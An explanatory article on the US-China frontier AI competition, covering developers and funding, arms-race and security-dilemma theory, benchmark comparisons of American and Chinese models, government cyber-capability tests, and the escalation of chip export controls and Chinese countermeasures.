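# The frontier AI race between the United States and China, and the dispute over training on American models

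## What kind of race is this, and who is in it?

The frontier AI race is the competition between the United States and China to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Private companies do most of the building in both countries, but both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national security. American companies accuse some Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation, which means training models on the outputs of American ones in breach of the owners' rules.

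A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Building one takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish them so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. A model with published weights is called open-weight. News reports often call these models "open-source", a little loosely, since the training data usually stays private.

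### The companies

The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of his rocket company SpaceX. Google and Meta pay for AI largely out of advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic grew on money from private investors and now also have large sales. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. American developers mostly sell access to their strongest models and keep the weights private. However, Meta published the weights of its Llama models for several years, and OpenAI, Google and xAI have released the weights of some smaller or older models.

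The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing group, and five start-ups: DeepSeek in Hangzhou, Moonshot AI and Z.AI (Zhipu in Chinese) in Beijing, and MiniMax and StepFun in Shanghai. Other Chinese technology giants, including Tencent and TikTok's creator ByteDance, also build large models. Alibaba and the five start-ups all publish the weights of many of their models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, its 2026 flagship, which soon climbed the global open-source rankings, according to DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026).

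Alibaba can draw on its other businesses, but even it has turned to shareholders for 80 billion Hong Kong dollars to spend on AI. The start-ups depend on outside capital. Z.AI and MiniMax have listed in Hong Kong, and Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion between January and late August 2026, according to *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The Thai outlet Post Today (2026) reports that by October Moonshot had closed a funding round valuing it at $50 billion and was planning to list in 2027. StepFun has raised money from venture investors and funds linked to Shanghai's government.

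DeepSeek's funding has been unusual. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it from his hedge fund until June 2026, when it raised $7.4 billion from outsiders. Commercial investors accepted a five-year lock-up and no voting rights, but a state-backed AI fund was exempt from both conditions, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China's AI IPO Rush* (2026). Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026) reports that in October, DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion more. Citing company registration records, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* lists Tencent and two state-owned carriers, China Mobile and China Telecom, among the new investors.

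These sums are large, but small by American standards. Chinese developers have access to about a tenth as much funding as American ones, according to *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026). The revenue gap is wider. Huxiu (虎嗅网) puts the combined revenue of DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot at roughly $2 billion a year, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic.

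### Arms races, security dilemmas and spirals

Scholars of international relations use "arms race" more narrowly than newspapers do. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses as its benchmark the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays" of two or more states. The growth must come from the rivalry itself and not from domestic pressures, and the states must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace put ordinary growth in military budgets at 4 to 5 per cent a year in real terms, and growth during an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes 20 to 25. Other scholars set different thresholds, or none. A looser definition has no threshold and treats an arms race as a competition in which each state builds up its capability mainly in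 response to the other's build-up.

States can end up in such a competition without wanting one. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind. As the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* notes, John Herz coined the term in 1950. The classic treatment, Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), contrasts states with householders. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but the big fleet that Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also cut off German trade and colonies, whether or not British leaders intended that.

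Jervis's spiral model follows the dilemma through time:

1. One state, wanting only to be safe, adds weapons.
2. Its rival can see the weapons but not the motive, and adds weapons too.
3. The first state knows that its own build-up was defensive and assumes that the rival knows it as well, so it takes the response for aggression and builds again.
4. After a few rounds both have spent more and trust each other less, and neither is safer.

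In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser (1997) pointed out a weakness in this argument. A government that cannot tell whether its rival's arms are defensive or offensive learns nothing from them about the rival's motives, so it has no rational reason to change its opinion of the rival. For hostility to grow, the government has to suspect that its rival was already safe and is arming for some other reason. In Jervis's account, the severity of the dilemma also depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether outsiders can tell defensive tools from offensive ones. That distinction is hard to make with AI, because a model that finds flaws in software is as useful to the people who exploit them as to the people who patch them.

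The supposed missile gap of the late 1950s is the standard case. In late 1957, shortly after Sputnik, the CIA forecast that the Soviet Union would have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960, and the US Air Force forecast 500. The real number at the end of 1960 was two, as Greg Thielmann writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap that year, won, and appointed Robert McNamara as defence secretary. McNamara recalled in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Robert McNamara* that he took about three weeks to establish that the gap favoured the United States. A formal intelligence estimate of September 1961, the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, lowered the estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Air Force intelligence dissented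 and put the number at about 50.

The American build-up went ahead anyway. The Strategic Air Command asked for 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and McNamara recommended 1,000. He based that figure on what he estimated the Soviet Union could build in seven years, because nobody knew what it would build, and it built less than he had estimated. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and another 656 launchers on submarines, according to McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967). He later believed that this surplus had stimulated the massive Soviet build-up that followed.

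Not everyone accepts that last step, and McNamara was hardly a neutral witness to it. Michael Krepon recounts the objections in *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014). The strategist Albert Wohlstetter dismissed the idea of an "action-reaction" cycle as a tautology. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, observed that the Soviets built up when the United States did and kept building when it slowed down. *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021) makes a similar case at book length. Two simultaneous build-ups therefore do not prove a spiral without evidence that one caused the other.

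It is beyond dispute that the numbers were false and that they suited many people. Thielmann notes that inflated estimates helped the Air Force institutionally and the Democrats politically. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated too, and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. Companies and officials who describe a rival's progress in AI can also benefit from overstating it.

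### Three contests under one name

Talk of "the AI race" usually conflates three contests. In one, companies compete for customers, researchers and capital, and national borders matter less than headlines suggest. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google. China Money Network reports that DeepSeek decided to raise outside money because rival start-ups were trying to hire away its researchers. Some customers choose foreign models. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that Harvey, an American maker of legal software, has adopted Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

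States are also competing for economic and technological power. In July 2017 China's government announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in September Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would lead the world. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cited both statements as part of a worsening international climate. Scharre's historical parallel illustrates the stakes. China's share of world manufacturing fell from roughly a third in 1790 to 6 per cent in 1900, by which time Europe had industrialised and China had not. The spread of machines through whole economies made the difference, and a country with the best AI model in the world could still be slow to spread AI through its economy.

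Militaries are also in the race. Scharre worries mainly about speed. If one side lets machines make battlefield decisions, the other may feel that it has to do the same to keep up, even if the machines decide badly. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that if leaders come to see masses of cheap autonomous weapons as decisive, the pressure to out-produce a rival will also grow, as in any ordinary arms race. Military spending on AI does not yet fit that pattern. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget and described the situation as an "adoption competition", which the side with the more adaptable military organisation would win.

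The same chips and models can serve all three contests, which is much of the reason for American export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad. But a Chinese start-up can overtake an American one on a coding test without shifting the military balance.

### Is "arms race" the right term?

Scharre argues that the competition is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity rather than a weapon, and because military spending on it is far too small. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. Private investment is much larger, but most of it does not go into weapons. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) also calls the term "arms race" inaccurate, because only a minority of the AI capabilities that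 countries pursue are purely military and because weapons, unlike AI, do not raise productivity once they are built.

Other critics focus more on the term's political effects. Pascal and Hwang (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better than an arms-race approach. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that American politicians routinely use race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that one country must win, to argue for lighter regulation at home.

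The objection that private firms build most AI has weakened since 2021, at least for China. A state-backed fund now votes on DeepSeek's affairs, and state-owned carriers hold part of its newest funding round. The objection about spending has held up better, since Scharre's later figure of 1 per cent is far below what would count as an abnormal military build-up. AI also has no finish line, but neither did the Anglo-German naval race, so this objection counts against the word "race" more than against "arms race".

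Some of those who still call it a race think it may have a finish line. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, and the superintelligence that might soon follow it. If the first state to get there could gain a decisive advantage over every other, that prospect alone might set off an intense security dilemma and an arms race. The three doubt that this race has begun, because they do not see the level of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race, the US government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, and it is not clear that China is pursuing the same goal.

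The disagreement over "arms race" is partly about AI itself. If AI is like electricity, whoever comes second still benefits, and the term is misleading. If crossing some threshold first brings lasting dominance, the term fits better than its critics allow. "Security dilemma" has wider support. Scharre prefers it, Rendall and colleagues use it alongside "arms race", and *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) applies it even while assuming that there is no arms race. The competition between the United States and China is not an arms race by Wallace's budget test, but it could be one by the looser, causal definition if each government's steps turn out to be mainly responses to the other's.

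### Chronology

- July 2017: China's government sets the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.
- October 2022: the US government restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China.
- November 2024: a US congressional commission calls for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI.
- January 2025: DeepSeek publishes the weights of its reasoning model R1.
- July 2025: the White House issues *Winning the Race*, its AI action plan.
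- February 2026: Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of unauthorised distillation.
- June 2026: DeepSeek takes outside investment for the first time.
- November 2026: Anthropic sells shares to the public for the first time.

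## How far apart are American and Chinese models?

Wallace's definition of an arms race requires rivals with roughly comparable capabilities. Since early 2025, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by four to nine months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. US government testers found a lag of about eight months in spring 2026. The gap on the index then narrowed until the summer, but another tester's December results show the American lead growing again.

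### How the index works

Developers and outside testers measure AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. A single benchmark soon stops distinguishing the leading models because they all score near 100 per cent, so the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

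Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or index score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from test results alone, without using release dates, compute or the developer's name. It fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

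ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a steep slope of 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 25 per cent on ARC-AGI, and one at 150 should score 72 per cent. On WeirdML, which is equally difficult but has a slope of 0.08, the same two models should score 39 and 59 per cent.

A point on the index is meaningful only in relation to something else, such as task length or calendar time. When the index was new, Epoch AI found that models scoring 5 points higher had roughly double the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. At that rate, one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress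 at the frontier.

### The gap since 2023

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the American think tank SCSP, uses the index to argue that the American lead needs protecting. It puts the gap at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 (when DeepSeek published R1), and 9 in November 2025. A later comparison scores Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158. SCSP describes the charted values as visual approximations.

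Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026 confirm the pattern but differ on some numbers. The gap fell from about 24 points to 14 during September 2023, as stronger Chinese models came out, so a single figure for that month means little. The current scores also give a gap of 3 points for January 2025. For November 2025 they give 7, while SCSP's figure of 9 matches an older set of scores. Old models' scores change because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in. Fable 5 now scores 162.5 and Kimi K3 157.3, still a gap of about 5.

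At 14 points a year, those gaps equal about two and a half months in January 2025, six months in November 2025 and four and a half months in July 2026. This conversion doesn't work for 2023, when the frontier was rising by only 6 points a year and a 14-point gap would have meant a lag of more than two years.

Counting the months between releases avoids that problem. Epoch AI did this for 2023 to 2025, treating scores within 1 point as equal, and found an average lag of seven months. The longest lag was 14 months, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the first Chinese model to match it, in May 2024. The table below applies a stricter rule to the September 2026 scores, counting the time until a Chinese model equalled or beat each American one.

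| American model | Score | Released | First Chinese model to reach that score | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 136.6 | Sept 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 4 months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 142.7 | Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 7 months |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 147.1 | Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Jan 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0 | Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 (Z.AI) | Apr 2026 | 8 months |
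| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.1 | Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | May 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 156.2 | Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 5 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 158.6 | Mar 2026 | none by 13 August 2026 | | |

These lags are approximate. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, or three to seven months behind the American trend. The measured lag also depends on when models are released. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026, but at the usual rate of progress, 8 points takes about seven months.

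R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, scored between o1-mini and o1. It was one of the first models outside OpenAI to reason at length before answering, and anyone could download it. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a fall of $1 trillion in the value of American technology shares.

Kimi K3 is a much larger model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at any one time, and room for about a million tokens, or word fragments, of text and images. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

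In mid-August K3 was level with Google's best model on Epoch AI's index and ahead of anything from Meta or xAI. The American lead came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. China's best models came from several developers, with Alibaba's and DeepSeek's newest within about 2 points of K3. Gul argues that this depth, which a comparison of each country's best model doesn't show, is China's main strength.

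### What government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the American frontier and called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The table gives the percentage of tasks that V4 Pro and two American models solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
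|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and PhD-level science) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; non-public) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
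| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning; semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and came close to GPT-5.5. It fell far behind on the last three tests, two of which use tasks that developers cannot simply download. CAISI combined the results using a statistical model much like Epoch AI's, in which every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical task were more than ten times V4 Pro's.

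The gap looked smaller on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks, where CAISI calculated that V4 Pro matched American models about two months old. DeepSeek itself acknowledged a longer lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two competitors, so its finding needs checking. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to rule out a faulty set-up. Epoch AI's index also supports the finding. V4 Pro scored 149.2 on that index, just below GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. An updated V4 Pro scored 155.2 in August.

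CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), but only on cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests:

- ExploitBench sets 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target machine. The best American models managed it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.
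- "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models finished in six and seven.

The simulated network had no active defenders, so one success in ten does not mean K3 could break into a well-protected company. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a criminal who can only use the public versions, the practical difference could therefore be smaller than the difference in scores.

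### The autumn of 2026

Reports in 2026 described a narrowing gap. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the gap at an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. In September, Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap "narrow and fragile". In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record.

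By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months. The newest scores come from the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that K3 scored 57 on it in July, close behind Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. On 8 December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, compared with a gap of 4 points in January.

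The January and December figures come from different tests. Artificial Analysis has since moved to a fifth version of its index, which gives 60 per cent of the weight to unpublished questions and 55 per cent to complex tasks that a model carries out as an agent over many steps. Changes in scores within this version are better evidence that the gap really grew. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 to 18. These points are on a different scale from Epoch AI's, so they do not convert into months at the same rate.

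### Compute and money

American developers have a much larger advantage in compute than in test scores. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American developer has computing power equivalent to 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek.

Estimates of the computation used in single training runs differ by a similar factor. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, each of which is one step of arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that training used 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released that September. Grok 4's figure is about 33 times as large, though Epoch AI labels both estimates speculative.

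Chinese developers have achieved a lot with less compute. R1 used about a fifth of the compute of the original GPT-4 and scored nearly 14 points higher. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months after Grok 4, came within 3 points of it with less than a hundredth of the estimated compute. Better methods explain part of this, and the contribution of training on American models' outputs is disputed. More compute still lets a company run more experiments and serve more customers, and US chip restrictions target that advantage.

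The financial gap is also large. Yap estimates that funding differs by about ten to one, and the revenue of the leading specialist developers differs by about fifty to one. All of these figures compare companies rather than countries, and they leave out most of what Google, Alibaba and other large groups spend on their own data centres.

### Where the measures mislead

Developers can train a model for particular benchmarks, raising its score without making it much better at anything else. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so its index may understate the gap between Chinese and American models. V4 Pro's weak results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 fit that explanation, as does the drop by Chinese models on Artificial Analysis's new index. But the unpublished tests also tend to involve longer and harder work. Chinese models may be worse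 at such work, and these results cannot separate the two causes.

The gap between two models' percentage scores also shrinks as a test gets easier for both. By Epoch AI's formula, models at 145 and 155 on the index should score 48 and 88 per cent on ARC-AGI, a difference of 40 percentage points. Models at 155 and 165 should score 88 and 98 per cent, a difference of only 10 percentage points, even though the capability gap on the index is the same.

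The gap can narrow on the index while widening in practical work. Suppose that every 5 points on the index double the length of the tasks a model can handle. If an American model can handle four-hour tasks, a Chinese model 7 points behind can handle tasks of about an hour and a half. A year later, the American model has gained 14 points and can handle tasks of about 28 hours, while a Chinese model now 5 points behind can handle tasks of about 14 hours. The index gap has shrunk by 2 points, but the difference in task length has grown from about two and a half hours to about 14.

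Similarly, K3 was only 5 points behind Fable 5 on the general index, yet it completed the simulated network attack far less often than the best American models. The attack has 32 steps, so small differences in reliability add up. A general score also averages over skills in which a model may be unusually strong or weak, which is why *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits the measure into four abilities.

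Public rankings leave out most unreleased models. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, for instance, is listed as unreleased in Epoch AI's data and has no index score. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones, the public scores understate their lead. American companies also use their models to build the next ones. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from less than 1 per cent to 26 per cent. CFR had already suggested in its article on V4 that the real gap might be widening.

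For many customers, price matters as much as rank. In May CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. By December that advantage had largely gone, according to Huxiu. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index at an average of $1.01 a task, while Z.AI's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. A model with a low price per token can still cost more per task if it uses many more tokens.

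Adoption is harder to measure. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Chinese open models account for most of the world's AI workloads. That is hard to reconcile with the revenue figures, even considering that people can run open-weight models without paying the developer. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They found that Chinese and American scientists engage with Chinese open models at similar rates, and that programmers in both countries adopted them quickly, although growth levelled off sooner in the United States.

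American patents often cite Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly mention Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use Chinese models more than they are willing to disclose. They also found that open-weight models modified by outside developers repeatedly matched or beat the originals of the same size. A ranking of official releases does not capture this improvement.

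## How have chip controls and countermeasures escalated?

The American lead is largest in compute, and the US government has spent four years trying to preserve that lead. It restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023, 2024 and November 2026. But between May 2025 and January 2026 it dropped, suspended or relaxed restrictions four times. China's government has responded with controls on minerals, and since 2025 it has discouraged or blocked its own companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

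### How the controls are meant to work

A developer can enlarge a training run by using more chips or faster ones, or by running them for longer. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip from 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, and developers typically get around 40 per cent of that. At that rate, Epoch AI's estimates of training compute imply that a 100-day run would need about 146,000 H200s for Grok 4 and about 4,400 for Qwen3-Max.

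A company with too few chips has to train smaller models or find more efficient methods. It also has to ration its chips among training, testing new ideas and answering customers' requests. The US government also restricts chip-making equipment so that Chinese factories cannot easily make substitutes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the US chip export rules. The rules rarely ban a sale outright. Exporters apply for a licence, and BIS reviews applications either case by case or under a "presumption of denial", which usually means a refusal. The rules also cover chips that Taiwanese factories make for Nvidia, because those factories rely on American technology.

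### The first rounds, 2022 to 2024

The controls of 7 October 2022 covered advanced AI chips, the equipment for making them and the work of Americans at advanced Chinese chip plants. BIS argued that China could use the chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. China complained to the World Trade Organization that December.

A chip needed a licence if it exceeded two thresholds, one for total processing performance (TPP) and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. TPP is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia slowed the H100's links to other chips and sold the modified version to China as the H800. Jin and colleagues note that DeepSeek used H800s for V3 and R1.

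The Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the link-speed threshold. According to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies headquartered in China now also needed a licence wherever in the world they took delivery, and the presumption of denial covered all 22 countries under an American arms embargo. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

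| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | free until the October 2023 rules |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | free until April 2025, then under licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

China's countermeasures targeted minerals because it dominates the world supply of several minerals that chip-makers and arms manufacturers need. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands announced limits on chip-making equipment under American pressure, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. It did the same for some kinds of graphite three days after BIS announced the October 2023 rules. Both times it cited national security, as the United States had.

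In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security turned to limiting China's ability to make its own AI chips. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended export controls to more chip-making equipment, including some made outside the United States, and to high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI chip quickly enough for it to run without delays. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

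### The reversals of 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule. It extended chip licensing worldwide and controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Export Compliance Daily, it would have capped the number of chips most countries could buy, with an exception for a group of allies. Its stated aim was to keep advanced AI from hostile users while supplying countries that accepted security conditions.

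The rule never took full effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The US government reversed its policy on the H20 within three months. In April 2025 it told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, because buyers might use it in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. In July the government promised to grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a deal for Chinese rare-earth magnets and said he wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales.

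By then the Chinese government was less keen on the H20. Regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the chip, which the company denied having built, and officials urged Chinese firms to avoid it. In September they told large technology companies to stop buying another chip that Nvidia had made for China, according to the Financial Times.

The most direct exchange came that autumn. On 29 September BIS extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one, to stop firms from evading the list through subsidiaries. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, motors and weapons. China had required licences for seven of these metals since April, in response to American tariffs. The new rules would also have covered many foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent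 of the value. China's Commerce Ministry named the ownership rule among its grievances, and Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff.

Three weeks after China's announcement, both governments agreed to suspend their new rules. The American suspension ran from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The two leaders have since extended their wider trade truce to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

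China also restricted travel by people working in AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers would reveal secrets, or that the United States would detain an executive to gain leverage in negotiations. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. China published no formal rule, so these limits are harder to document than the mineral controls.

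### Permission to sell the H200

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. By TPP, the H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20. BIS put the change into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The main conditions were these:

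- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- Exports could not delay any American customer's order.
- An independent American laboratory had to test the chips before they left the country.
- The buyer had to screen anyone using the chips remotely.

BIS cited the need to preserve American leadership in AI. The cap and the rule on delays serve that purpose, but the payment to the government makes sense only as part of a commercial bargain.

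Few chips arrived at first. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China's government was withholding permission to import them. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent take some deliveries, but the companies had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

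By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report summarised in ServerNews' *Таможня не даёт добро* (2026). On a rough conversion, those chips have about five times the computing power that Huxiu's figures imply for DeepSeek. Chinese companies wanted to buy the H200, but Chinese import policy had come to restrict sales more than American export policy did. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

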